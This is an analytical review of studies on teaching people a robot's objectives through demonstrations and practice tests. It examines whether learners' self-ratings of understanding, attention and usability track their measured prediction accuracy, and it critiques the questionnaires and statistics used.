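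At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" on a five-point scale and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The 149 students who completed the study scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes than after lectures. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student after an active class would outscore about two-thirds of students after a lecture. But students rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after active classes.

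The robot experiments are uncomfortably similar to this study. Watching demonstrations is like attending a lecture, while taking practice tests and seeing corrections is like attempting the problems first. In both kinds of experiment, people rate their learning before they take the test. Deslauriers and colleagues also used the ratings to compare teaching methods, as robot researchers do, and the ratings favored the method that taught less.

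The researchers propose three causes. One is fluency, or how smoothly the teaching runs. Students who agreed that the instructor was effective rated their learning about half a standard deviation higher, and once the researchers accounted for this, whether the class had been active made no significant difference to the ratings. Some of this link may arise because the questions about effectiveness and learning are nearly the same. The researchers tried to rule this out by interviewing students. The students said they judged effectiveness by clear explanations, organisation and flow, and could imagine learning little from an effective teacher, for example because they were tired.

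A second cause is that beginners may lack the knowledge they need to judge their own progress. Among students who already knew more physics, how much they felt they had learned matched their test scores more closely. Everyone in the robot experiments is a beginner, because the researchers hide what the objects mean. However, there is some dispute about how badly beginners judge themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that part of non-experts' tendency to overrate themselves is a statistical effect. Some people with very low scores were unlucky on the test, so their self-ratings will look inflated even if they are fair.

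The third proposed cause is that students mistake effort for failure. In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 said the active classes felt disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf tested this idea in *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019). Participants tried two ways of studying, such as quizzing themselves and rereading, and then chose one for future use. People who found a method more effortful tended to think it taught them less, and so were less likely to choose it. In the study that also measured long-term memory, those who chose the more effortful method remembered more.

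The 2021 robot studies only partly fit this pattern. With the clearer grids, people noticed that they were working harder, and they scored higher on hard tests. But they didn't rate the demonstrations as significantly less informative, so it isn't clear that they took the extra effort as a sign of poor teaching.

Active teaching doesn't always make students feel that they have learned less. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which each student experienced both kinds of session, medical students felt that they had learned more in the active ones. The researchers suggest that people who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. But *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which, as in the Harvard experiment,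 students in more active classes felt that they had learned less. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. Students were not assigned to classes at random, so other differences between the classes may explain some of the gap.

### What self-ratings measure across many studies

Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that people's ratings of their own knowledge were most closely related to motivation and satisfaction with the course. The ratings were moderately related to measured learning. That relationship was stronger when learners had practised rating themselves and received feedback on their accuracy, but was still weaker than the relationship with motivation. According to Armstrong and Fukami, in a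 commentary also called *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, the analysis covered 166 studies and 41,237 learners, three-quarters of them university students.

A moderate relationship between ratings and learning means that people who rate their understanding higher probably know somewhat more on average. But a group may also give higher ratings because it enjoyed the teaching more, so researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether it learned more.

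Armstrong and Fukami also point out that ratings matched measured learning more closely when people judged how much they currently knew than when they judged how much they had gained. In the robot questionnaires, the understanding question is about a person's current level and the improvement question is about a gain. To rate an improvement, a person has to remember what they believed before the demonstration and compare it with what they believe now. The understanding question is therefore probably the better guide to what someone knows, even though it yields many fewer answers.

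### Believing that one could explain it

Self-ratings can also be too high because people haven't yet tried to use what they think they know. Psychologists call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

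Predicting a robot's route is partly like following a procedure and partly like understanding a mechanism. Someone can follow the rule "go round the mud" without understanding how the weights produce the route, but they need that understanding to know when the rule fails. It is therefore hard to guess how much people in these experiments overestimate their understanding. Teaching by video may make them overestimate it more. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* lists several reasons why viewers may overestimate what they have learned from such videos, including that someone has just explained the subject to them and that they are watching moving pictures. Robot demonstrations also use moving pictures, but they are only loosely like an explanation, since the robot shows its route without explaining it.

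The robot researchers could test for the illusion with little extra work by borrowing two parts of Rozenblit and Keil's method. They could show participants examples of shallow and deep understanding of a robot before asking for a rating, so that everyone used the scale in a similar way. They could also ask participants to rate their understanding again after the six prediction tests. If ratings fell sharply, the earlier ones were probably high because people had not yet tried to predict anything difficult.

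Researchers who design AI systems that explain their decisions face the same problem. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn against relying on what people report about such systems or on proxy tasks, which stand in for the activity that researchers care about. Drawing a route on a small grid is arguably a proxy task too, because nobody in these experiments had to work with a robot. If ratings and predictions disagree, the predictions are better evidence of whether someone can anticipate the robot on a grid, but they don't show how well that person would work beside it.

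### When people liked the teaching that seemed to work

People who feel they understand a robot better can also have learned more about it. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, compared three ways of teaching people about a robot. With the direct method, software chose all the examples. With the custom method, participants set up a situation and asked what the robot would do in it. With the hybrid method, they could divide their examples between the two. Each of the 24 participants learned about three simulated robots, using a different method for each and up to 25 examples per robot. One robot carried out rescue tasks in a fixed order of priority, another looked for the nearest odd-numbered door, and the third sorted recycling on a conveyor belt.

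The researchers defined a person's knowledge as the share of situations in which they correctly predict the robot's next action. They estimated it with 20 multiple-choice questions, half chosen at random and half by the researchers. Participants also ranked the robot's possible objectives. With all three robots, participants did better on the prediction questions after the hybrid method than after the direct one, and about as well as after the custom method. With the recycling robot, they averaged 90% after the hybrid method and 68% after the direct method.

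Participants preferred the hybrid method to the direct one, and three-quarters wanted both kinds of example and the freedom to choose the mix. Ninety-two percent rated the custom examples as important to their learning. One participant said that people could easily run through the software's examples without paying attention if they could not make their own.

The evidence that people preferred one method is stronger than the evidence that it taught them more. The differences between the three methods were not significant for predictions or for the ranking of objectives, and the difference in how people rated the learning experience was only just significant. Each participant used each method with only one robot, so the averages of 90% and 68% come from eight people each. The direct method also chose its examples with an older algorithm, by Huang and colleagues, while the hybrid method used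 a new one, so some of the difference between them could be due to the algorithm and not to the freedom to ask questions.

Even so, participants' sense of understanding might plausibly match their learning more closely here, because they can test their beliefs. A participant who suspects that the recycling robot prefers some items to others can set up a conveyor belt to check. If the robot doesn't act as they expected, they find out at once that they were wrong. Such feedback on their beliefs is one of the conditions under which Sitzmann and colleagues found that self-ratings match learning more closely. Someone who only watches examples may never discover that they would have predicted the wrong action.

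### What the ratings are good for

Confidence ratings can help explain a wrong answer. Ana, the hypothetical participant who drew the straight route through the mud, may be certain that mud hardly matters, or she may have had no idea and picked the shorter route. Her regret is the same in both cases. A teacher needs to show her a demonstration that contradicts her belief if she is certain, but almost any clear example of the trade-off would help if she is guessing. Lee compares confidence with the difficulty of the tests, but researchers could also compare it with each answer and count how often people are confidently wrong. Confident errors are probably the most worrying ones outside the laboratory, because a person who is unsure what a robot will do has a reason to keep their distance.

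Ratings are also a good way to find faults in the teaching, especially when people can explain their ratings. An odd result in the puzzlement ratings in the 2021 study led Lee to comments in which participants said that two different grids looked the same, so the group changed the procedure. Test scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because the people who saw the confusing sequence did better on the hard tests.

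Finally, how much people feel they are learning can affect how they choose to study. Someone who thinks the practice tests are teaching them nothing may skip them if given the choice, just as participants in Kirk-Johnson and colleagues' studies tended to avoid the methods that felt effortful. Teachers may be able to change this by telling people what to expect. Near the start of another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining that active classes can feel less effective than they are. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved significantly, although the course had no comparison group that missed the talk.

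None of these uses requires the ratings to replace a comprehension test. In one of Lee's later experiments, the group that rated its understanding highest made the worst predictions, so a researcher who had collected only the ratings would have recommended the teaching that group received.

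## Focused attention and perceived usability: what the engagement questionnaire measures

In Lee's two later experiments, participants rated six statements after the teaching in each domain. Lee adapted them from the User Engagement Scale, a questionnaire that other researchers had already tested. Three concern focused attention, or how absorbed people said they were, because Lee wanted to know whether his teaching method held their attention. The other three concern perceived usability, which here means freedom from frustration, confusion and strain. These replaced the single question about mental effort in his earlier studies.

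### A questionnaire for online shoppers

*A practical approach to measuring user engagement* (O'Brien, Cairns and Hall, 2018) describes user engagement as the depth of a person's investment in using a digital system, including their thoughts, time, feelings and actions. O'Brien first developed the engagement scale with online shoppers. She gave 440 of them more than 120 statements, shortened the list, and tried a shorter version on about 800 customers of one company. The finished scale had 31 statements in six factors. A factor is a group of statements that people tend to answer alike, which suggests that they measure the same thing.

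Later researchers who used all 31 statements mostly found four factors instead of six. O'Brien and her colleagues reanalysed the shopping surveys and also found four. These are focused attention, perceived usability, aesthetic appeal (how attractive the system looks) and reward (how worthwhile and interesting the experience was).

The 2018 short form keeps three statements per factor. The researchers tested it on answers from 344 people who had searched a large online collection of books and rated all 31 statements. They checked whether the three statements kept for a factor predicted the answers to the rest. The correlation was 0.69 for attention and 0.80 for usability, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 among the shoppers, so the short form is a reasonable substitute for the long one. Scores on the long form's attention factor also correlate with scores on other questionnaires about absorption.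 But none of this tests whether people who score higher learn more.

Participants answer each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score on a factor is the average of the three answers. The usability statements are all complaints, so researchers first subtract each answer from six, as *Beyond the TV* (2026) describes. Someone who gives 5 for frustration, 4 for confusion and 3 for strain gets 1, 2 and 3 after reversal, which average to a usability score of 2. Some researchers skip the reversal. *When Avatars Have Personality* (2025), a study of physicians who trained with virtual patients, reports a usability score of 1.67 and calls it very high. With the reversal, the same answers would give 4.33.

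### How Lee reworded the statements

| Factor | 2018 short form | Robot teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | "I lost myself in this experience." | "I was fully engaged with learning the game strategy." |
| | "I was absorbed in this experience." | "I was absorbed in this experience." |
| | "The time I spent using Application X just slipped away." | "The time I spent learning the game strategy passed by quickly." |
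| Perceived usability | "I felt frustrated while using this Application X." | "I felt frustrated while learning the game strategy." |
| | "I found this Application X confusing to use." | "I found learning the game strategy confusing." |
| | "Using this Application X was taxing." | "Learning the game strategy was taxing." |

"Application X" is a placeholder for the product people have used. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), for instance, replaces it with "the chatbot". Lee replaced it with an activity, which changes what people are rating. When a shopper finds a website confusing, the website is probably at fault, but a participant who finds "learning the game strategy" confusing may have had trouble with the software, the choice of demonstrations or the robot's trade-offs, or may have started with a wrong guess about yellow squares. The reworded statements seem to measure how hard the learning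 felt, so "usability" is a slightly misleading name.

The attention statements changed less, but the first one is now easier to agree with. The original wording was about losing oneself in something, which involves forgetting one's surroundings. A person can be "fully engaged with learning" while still keeping track of the time, and the new wording is also rather flattering to the respondent.

O'Brien and her colleagues expect researchers to insert the name of their own product, but warn that the existing evidence that the scale works no longer applies after heavier rewording. They also accept the use of single factors, as long as researchers don't present the result as a measure of engagement as a whole. Lee meets this condition because he reports attention and usability separately.

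### How consistently people answered

Cronbach's alpha is a measure of how consistently people answer the statements on a scale, and it normally lies between 0 (no consistency) and 1 (perfect consistency). If answers to every statement vary by the same amount,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha therefore rises when the answers agree more closely, and also when there are more statements to average. Researchers often look for a value of at least 0.7.

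| Scale | Experiment on feedback | Experiment on giving people the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all three statements | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Attention, without the statement on time | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Usability, all three statements | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Participants answered the usability statements consistently. By the formula, their alpha of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.67, while the 0.58 for attention corresponds to only 0.32. Removing a statement usually lowers alpha because fewer are left to average. But removing the attention statement about time passing quickly raised it, because answers to that statement correlated poorly with answers to the other two. Lee therefore dropped the statement from his analysis of both experiments.

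This is understandable, because a person may concentrate hard on 22 demonstrations and tests and still feel that they dragged on. The same statement was the weakest in both experiments, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the problem. However, the two samples may overlap, since Lee reports the same average regret for the full-feedback group in both. But dropping the statement also narrowed the scale. O'Brien and her colleagues define focused attention as feeling absorbed and losing track of time, and the two remaining statements cover only absorption, in nearly the same words.

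The attention items in the original short form were more reliable. They scored 0.82 among the shoppers and 0.75 among the people searching for books, on a measure closely related to alpha. Lee's rewording may have caused some of the drop. His participants also gave mostly high answers, and when answers vary little, small inconsistencies have a larger effect on alpha.

An alpha of 0.65 suggests that about a third of the variation in people's attention scores is noise. This noise makes real differences look smaller. If one teaching method truly raised attention by 0.30 standard deviations, the measured rise would average about 0.24, and researchers would need more participants to detect it.

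### High attention scores leave little room for improvement

Across both experiments and both domains, the groups' average attention scores ranged from 4.15 to 4.52 out of 5. A participant who has already answered 5 to both statements can't report more attention, even if the teaching improves. If six people in ten answer 5 to both, two answer 4 and two answer 3, the average is 4.4, and more than half of the group can't raise it.

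This ceiling hides gains more than losses, because a dull lesson could still lower the scores. It doesn't hide every gain, since Lee found a significant difference of 0.3 points between two of the groups in the experiment on giving people the weights. In the experiment on feedback, he found no effect of the teaching method on attention. Because the scores were so high and the scale so noisy, this is only weak evidence that the methods held attention equally well.

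It is unclear why Lee's participants rated their attention so highly. The physicians with the virtual patients averaged only 3.83 for attention, although they averaged 4.83 for reward. Moving shapes on a small grid are probably no more absorbing than a conversation with a patient, so the reworded statements may explain part of the gap. Lee's participants may also have been reluctant to admit inattention to the researchers who recruited them. The way the questionnaire was given may also have affected the ratings, since O'Brien and her colleagues mention an experiment in which people gave more favourable ratings on a computer than on paper or aloud.

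### Attention without understanding

People need to pay some attention to a robot's demonstrations to learn its objective, but attention isn't enough. In the experiment on feedback, average attention was nearly the same in the delivery domain (4.32) and the skateboard domain (4.28), although people found the skateboard robot much harder to predict. An attentive participant may be memorising routes or looking for confirmation of a wrong theory.

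A low attention score would be more useful, because if a group predicted badly and reported being bored, the researchers would have a reason to shorten or enliven the lesson before changing the choice of demonstrations. If the group predicted badly despite reporting close attention, they should look first at the demonstrations or the difficulty of the domain. Either way, they need a separate test of what people learned. *Juicy or Dry?* (2025), which compares designs for interactive infographics, also treats engagement and information retention as separate outcomes.

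### Bad teaching or useful effort

Usability scores varied much more than attention scores, from 2.64 to 3.82 between groups and domains, so they have room to rise or fall. They also differed clearly between domains. The average was 3.57 for the delivery robot and 2.89 for the skateboard robot in the experiment on feedback, and 3.70 and 3.13 in the other experiment. The same participants used the same software for both robots, so if the statements measured only how well the software worked, the two robots' scores should have been about equal.

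The skateboard lesson was harder and about twice as long, and either difference could have made it feel taxing. People who received only the numerical weights, with no demonstrations to work through, gave the two domains similar scores (3.82 and 3.69). This suggests that the scores depend mainly on how much work people do during the lesson, and less on how hard the objective is to apply afterwards.

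A low score is therefore difficult to interpret. One participant with the full feedback loop wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." This could be a complaint about a confusing lesson, or it could equally describe practice tests working as intended, exposing wrong beliefs while there is still time to correct them. The participant added that more examples and practice might have helped, so the feedback may have revealed the misunderstanding without fully correcting it. The physics students at Harvard also felt frustrated in the classes that taught them more.

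Researchers can partly resolve this by looking at usability and regret together. If two groups learn about the same robot and one finds the lesson more tiring, the extra effort was probably worthwhile if that group also predicts better. If it doesn't, some of that effort was wasted. The comparison has to be within one domain, because a hard domain can lower usability and raise regret regardless of the teaching.

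Looking at the three usability statements separately might also help. A lesson that people call taxing may have made them think, but people who are still confused at the end have probably missed something. O'Brien and her colleagues cite a webcast-viewing study where the long form's usability statements split into two groups, one about the mental demands of the task and the other about feelings towards the system. Lee's participants answered the three statements fairly similarly, though a correlation of 0.67 means that answers to one statement explain less than half of the variation in answers to another. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* later used the "taxing" statement alone to measure cognitive load, or mental effort. That avoids mixing effort with frustration, but researchers can't calculate alpha for a single statement.

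### Doubts about engagement as a concept

Some researchers doubt that engagement is a single, measurable thing. In *What is User Engagement?*, Jansen, Guan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 241 articles published between 1993 and 2023. Sixty didn't define user engagement. They used software to compare the 181 definitions in the remaining articles, scoring each pair from 0 (unrelated in meaning) to 1 (identical). About 96% of the pairs scored below 0.5. Even among articles on social media, about 80% did.

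Some researchers measured engagement with questionnaires, while others counted clicks, posts or minutes. Only 34 of the articles combined different types of measure. Jansen and his colleagues point out that a person who clicks a lot may be enjoying a system or lost in it. They recommend measuring something more specific, such as attention, and using "user engagement" only as a label for a family of measures.

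The similarity scores may exaggerate the disagreement. The definitions ranged from 2 to 72 words, and a very short definition can score low against a long one even if both writers had the same idea in mind. The variety of measures is stronger evidence of disagreement, because a count of clicks and a questionnaire about absorption could rank the same users in opposite orders.

O'Brien's own data give some support to each side. In her second shopping survey, 30 of the 31 statements were clearly related to one general factor, which accounted for half the variation in people's answers. She would expect this if engagement were one thing with several parts. In the first survey, however, only one of the seven attention statements was more than weakly related to the general factor. Among the people searching for books, the "taxing" statement was not clearly related to the general factor either. The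 researchers suggest that the search was too easy for strain to matter.

Lee avoids the worst of this problem by never combining attention and usability into a total. A total would be hard to interpret because an absorbing but difficult lesson with 4.5 for attention and 2.5 for usability would get the same result as an easy, boring one with those scores reversed. The two scores can also vary separately in other settings. *AttentiveLearn* (2026), a three-week study of lessons that respond to where learners look, reports higher attention in one group than in the other but almost identical usability (3.33 and 3.35). The difference in attention was no longer significant after a correction for testing several scales.

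Choosing a narrower concept helps only if the questionnaire's statements match it. Lee's usability score still mixes frustration, confusion and effort, and his attention score measures only the absorption that people notice and are willing to report.

### Checking attention without relying on self-reports

Researchers could add attention checks, questions that anyone who watched the demonstration can answer, such as which way the robot went round the mud. A correct answer would show that the person saw the route, though not that they understood why the robot took it. In the experiment on feedback, Lee and colleagues removed one participant who had needed an unusually large number of demonstrations and tests, because repeated failures on similar tests suggested inattention. But an attentive person with a persistent misunderstanding could have needed just as many.

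Checks would also help identify careless answers to the questionnaire. Someone who clicks "agree" for all six statements without reading them gets 4 for attention and, after reverse scoring, 2 for usability. A learner who was absorbed but struggling could get the same scores.

Response times take no extra effort to collect online. A participant who leaves a demonstration after one second can't have studied it. Long times are ambiguous, because the person may be thinking, confused or doing something else. O'Brien and her colleagues make a similar point about time spent on a task, which may indicate either engagement or disorientation. They describe one attempt to distinguish the two, in which a researcher delayed the results of some online searches to frustrate people and recorded the electrical activity of their skin. Response times alone are better for identifying participants who skipped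 the demonstration than for ranking how closely the others studied it.

Eye tracking could provide more specific evidence by showing whether a participant looked along the muddy route that the robot rejected. If they never looked at the mud patch, they probably didn't weigh its penalty against the extra steps. If they did look, they may still have drawn the wrong conclusion, so the prediction tests would still be necessary. The equipment is a practical obstacle because Lee's participants took part online.

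Researchers who work with physical robots already use gaze, posture and facial expressions to estimate engagement automatically. *Deep Learning Approaches for User Engagement Detection in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ravandi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews software that learns to do this from recordings of people and ratings of how engaged they were. The ratings come from trained observers or from the participants themselves. Software trained on self-reports would tend to reproduce their errors, including any caused by reluctance to admit boredom. Recording whether a participant looked at the mud avoids this problem, because nobody has to judge how engaged the person was.

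## An experiment that changed the feedback: regret moved and the ratings did not

In their 2024 experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether people learn a robot's reward function better when the teaching responds to their mistakes. They measured regret, attention, usability, improvement and understanding in the same people, which makes it possible to check whether the measures agree. They recruited 206 adults online, aged 18 to 67, and analysed the results of 204. Everyone learned about both the delivery robot and the skateboard robot, with half starting on each, and drew each robot's route on six new grids.

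The three groups, of 68 people each, differed in the feedback they received:

- **Open feedback loop.** People saw only demonstrations, which the software had chosen in advance with the counterfactual method from the 2022 study.
- **Partial feedback loop.** People also took a practice test after each lesson and saw a correction if they got it wrong.
- **Full feedback loop.** After a mistake, people also saw a further demonstration and took more tests until they got one right.

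People might learn more just because they see more examples, so the researchers gave every group the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 in the delivery domain and 22 in the skateboard domain.

### One lesson, from demonstration to retest

A lesson covers a few related facts about the weights, such as the lowest and highest possible penalties for mud. The lessons introduce the features gradually, as some lessons in the 2022 study did. Suppose Ben, the hypothetical participant who thinks mud is disastrous, is in the full-feedback group.

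1. **First demonstration.** The robot takes two extra steps to avoid a mud patch, which sets the lower limit on the mud penalty.
2. **Second demonstration.** The robot drives through mud when going round would take four extra steps, which sets the upper limit. Ben misses this.
3. **Practice test.** On a new, cluttered grid, the robot should cross one mud patch, because the detour takes four extra steps. Ben draws the detour.
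4. **Correction.** The software shows him the best route next to his own.
5. **Remedial demonstration.** The software compares the two routes, works out that Ben has missed the upper limit, and demonstrates it again on an uncluttered grid.
6. **Retest.** Ben draws a route on another cluttered grid. If he gets it right, he moves on. If not, the software stops showing demonstrations and gives him only tests and corrections until he succeeds.

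With the partial loop, Ben would move on after the correction. With the open loop, he would only watch demonstrations, and neither he nor the software would detect his mistake. Education research has found that people learn more when they spend some of their study time on tests (the testing effect), so the researchers kept testing people who failed.

To choose the next example, the software keeps a large set of guesses about the weights that Ben may believe in, and a number for how plausible each guess is. Engineers call this a particle filter. After each demonstration or answer, the software multiplies the plausibility of every guess by

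1, if the guess agrees with the new evidence, or
e^(2 μ · x), if it does not.

Here x is the guess, a point on the sphere of unit-length weights. The new evidence cuts the sphere in half, and μ is the direction from the cut towards the half that agrees with the evidence. The product μ · x is 0 on the cut and −1 at the farthest point on the wrong side, so the multiplier falls gradually from 1 to about 0.14. After Ben draws the detour, guesses in which mud is worse than four steps become more plausible. The group's earlier model discarded every guess that contradicted a demonstration, so it could not represent someone who had watched a demonstration without learning what it showed. The new model can represent such a person, and if an answer contradicts nearly all of its guesses, the software adds new ones that fit the answer. The software then takes 25 widely spread guesses, works out which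 route each would lead Ben to expect, and looks for an example that would correct those expectations.

### What happened to each measure

The researchers expected the full loop to do best on every measure, including participants' predictions and ratings, followed by the partial loop and then the open loop. In a poster presented before the experiment, *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons planned to use people's reports of improvement to measure how efficiently they learned. Lee's thesis gives the averages for each group.

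| Measure | Domain | Open | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret (lower is better) | Delivery | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| | Skateboard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Focused attention | Delivery | 4.28 | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| | Skateboard | 4.31 | 4.36 | 4.17 |
| Perceived usability | Delivery | 3.53 | 3.49 | 3.69 |
| | Skateboard | 3.21 | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| Improvement | Delivery | 3.43 | 3.27 | 3.44 |
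| | Skateboard | 3.27 | 2.95 | 3.13 |
| Understanding | Delivery | 3.81 | 3.88 | 4.02 |
| | Skateboard | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.29 |

Averaged over both domains, regret was 0.42 with the open loop, 0.29 with the partial loop and 0.24 with the full loop. Only the open and full groups differed reliably. If the open and full loops taught equally well, a gap at least this large would appear by chance less than 3% of the time (p = .027, adjusted for the three comparisons between groups).

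Most of the gap came from the skateboard domain, where regret was 0.62 with the open loop and 0.33 with the full loop (p = .014). The delivery domain contributed only about a seventh. Part of this imbalance comes from the scaling of the weights, which makes a wasted step count for much more in the skateboard domain. Measured in ordinary steps, the full group's advantage was about 0.41 of a step per test with the skateboard and 0.24 with the delivery robot. Scaling can't explain all of the imbalance, because the full group's regret was 47% lower than the open group's in the skateboard domain and only 24% lower in the delivery domain, and these percentages don't depend on the scale.

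The 43% reduction means that the average person in the full group lost about 2.5 fewer points over the six skateboard tests than the average person in the open group. The hypothetical participant who ignored the skateboard lost 2.6 points, so the full loop prevented roughly one such mistake per person.

### Which part of the feedback helped

The partial group achieved about three-quarters of the full group's reduction in regret, although its average regret did not differ reliably from either other group's. In the delivery domain, the partial and full groups had nearly the same regret. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the remedial demonstrations and retests, the most elaborate part of the method, add much to a test and a correction. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* later adopted the partial loop, which seems reasonable given these results because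 it is simpler.

Practice may explain some of the benefit. People in the partial and full groups drew routes during the lessons, as they had to do in the final tests, while people in the open group only watched. Some of the open group's extra regret may reflect unfamiliarity with drawing routes in that domain rather than a poorer grasp of the weights. A group that practised drawing routes without seeing any corrections would help to separate the two explanations.

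The groups may also have received different amounts of teaching, even though their medians matched. In the full group, people who learned quickly finished early and people who kept failing got more tests. A few very long lessons could have raised the group's average number of demonstrations and tests without changing its median. The extra examples also went to the people who needed them most, as the method intends. To isolate the effect of choosing examples well, a researcher would have to give each struggling learner in the other groups just as many.

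Matching the medians also meant that the researchers couldn't have randomly assigned people among all three groups at once. They didn't know in advance how many demonstrations and tests the full group would need, so they ran that group first and then set the numbers for the others. People who signed up first may have differed from those who signed up later, for example in age or in experience with puzzle games.

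The researchers excluded two people, both from the full group. One passed every practice test and so never saw remedial teaching, and the other needed far more demonstrations and tests than anyone else. The first probably predicted well and the second badly, so removing both may have made little difference. If the second person's average regret had been as high as 2, including them would have raised the full group's average from 0.24 to about 0.27. Still, an equally inattentive person in the open group would have stayed in the analysis, because that group took no practice tests.

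### Choosing regret after the yes-or-no score showed nothing

Lee turned to regret as a measure only after the yes-or-no score had shown no significant effect. The published paper reports only regret, so its readers can't tell that there was an earlier result.

There are good reasons to prefer regret regardless of this result. It accounts for the size of a mistake, and Brown and Niekum had already used a version of it, as had Sanneman and Shah, so Lee did not invent a measure to suit his data. He also disclosed the failed analysis in his thesis, which researchers often don't do.

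Even so, testing two scores gives a researcher two chances of finding a difference by luck. If the teaching had no effect and the scores were unrelated, at least one of them would pass the usual 5% threshold almost 10% of the time. The real figure is lower because both scores come from the same routes, and a route with zero regret is always right. The strictest common correction doubles the p-value, which would move the main result from .027 to .054, just above the threshold. That correction is too strict for two closely related scores, but the result is still close to the threshold.

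The published statistics also suggest why the two scores might disagree. The group averages and the test statistic imply that individual participants' average regret had a standard deviation of about 0.39, compared with an overall average of about 0.32. Regret can't fall below zero, so a spread this wide means that most people had fairly low regret and a minority had very high regret. A few badly confused people in the open group could therefore account for much of the difference in regret, while affecting the yes-or-no score less.

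If this is what happened, the full loop mainly helped people who would otherwise have made large mistakes. That would be valuable, since large mistakes probably matter most around a real robot. It would also mean that "43% lower regret" poorly describes how much a typical participant benefited. Lee and colleagues put their data and code online, so other researchers could check this by comparing the groups' medians or by counting how many people in each group had very high regret.

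The size of the effect is uncertain. By the same calculation, the results are compatible with a true gap between the open and full groups of about 0.02 to 0.33. The full loop probably does help people predict the skateboard robot, but being confident of that would take a new experiment with regret named in advance as the main score. Lee's next experiment used regret again, but it had no demonstrations-only group, so it could not repeat this comparison.

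### What the ratings detected

None of the four ratings showed a reliable overall effect of feedback. Three of them did distinguish the delivery domain from the skateboard domain.

| Measure | Effect of feedback | Delivery average | Skateboard average | Effect of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | p = .028 | 0.18 | 0.45 | p < .001 |
| Attention | p = .21 | 4.32 | 4.28 | p = .54 |
| Usability | p = .13 | 3.57 | 2.89 | p < .001 |
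| Improvement | p = .22 | 3.38 | 3.12 | p < .001 |
| Understanding | p = .41 | 3.90 | 3.34 | p < .001 |

People found the skateboard lesson more tiring, thought that each demonstration or test helped them less, and felt that they understood the robot less well at the end. Their predictions were also worse by most measures, so they did not answer the understanding question at random or simply to please the researchers. The median answer to that question was 4 in both domains, though, so the difference is not visible from the medians alone.

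The design of the experiment partly explains why the ratings reflected that one robot was harder but not that one kind of feedback taught better. Each person rated the robots in both domains, so a habit of giving high ratings largely cancels out when the two are compared. But each person experienced only one kind of feedback, so the researchers had to compare different people, whose rating habits add noise.

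Participants could also compare the two robots as they moved from one to the other, and notice that the second was more confusing. But those in the open group had never seen a correction in the lessons, so they couldn't know that other teaching might have left them better informed. People may not be able to detect the effect of feedback they didn't receive.

### Why tests without further teaching felt worse

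Feedback did affect usability ratings in the skateboard domain, where the partial group rated its lessons at 2.64, compared with 3.21 for the open group (p = .006). In the delivery domain, the two groups gave nearly the same rating.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people get frustrated when a test exposes a gap in their understanding and the teaching moves on without filling it. Several people in the partial group asked for more demonstrations. One wrote that the strategy in the first game was confusing and that more demonstrations might have made it easier to understand.

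If the lack of further teaching were the main problem, however, the full group should have rated the skateboard lessons much higher than the partial group did. Its rating was 2.82, only slightly above the partial group's and well below the open group's, although neither difference was significant. A simpler explanation is that people dislike failing tests, whether or not more teaching follows. This would also explain why the groups' ratings were similar in the delivery domain, where people probably failed less often.

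An earlier summary of the experiment differs mainly on usability. *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) reports that the full loop reduced regret by 41% and that people rated it as more usable in one of the domains. The later paper reports a 43% reduction in regret and no significant usability advantage for the full loop in either domain.

### Why the missing effects do not show equal understanding

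Feedback may have affected the understanding ratings differently for the two robots. With the delivery robot, average ratings rose slightly with the amount of feedback, from 3.81 to 3.88 to 4.02. With the skateboard robot, the open group gave the highest average rating, 3.59, although its predictions were the worst. The partial and full groups averaged 3.15 and 3.29. The overall comparison could not detect this difference because averaging the two domains largely cancels the opposite patterns.

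Lee did not report a test of whether the effect of feedback on understanding differed between the domains, so the pattern may be due to chance. But it could also arise if practice tests lower people's ratings by exposing their mistakes. People make few mistakes with an easy robot, so what they learn from the corrections may outweigh the loss of confidence. With a hard robot, the group that has learned more may feel less sure of itself.

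The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects on the ratings. The gap in regret between the open and full groups was about 0.44 standard deviations. If the full loop had raised the understanding ratings by as much, a simple comparison of two groups of 68 people would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time, and it would usually have missed smaller effects.

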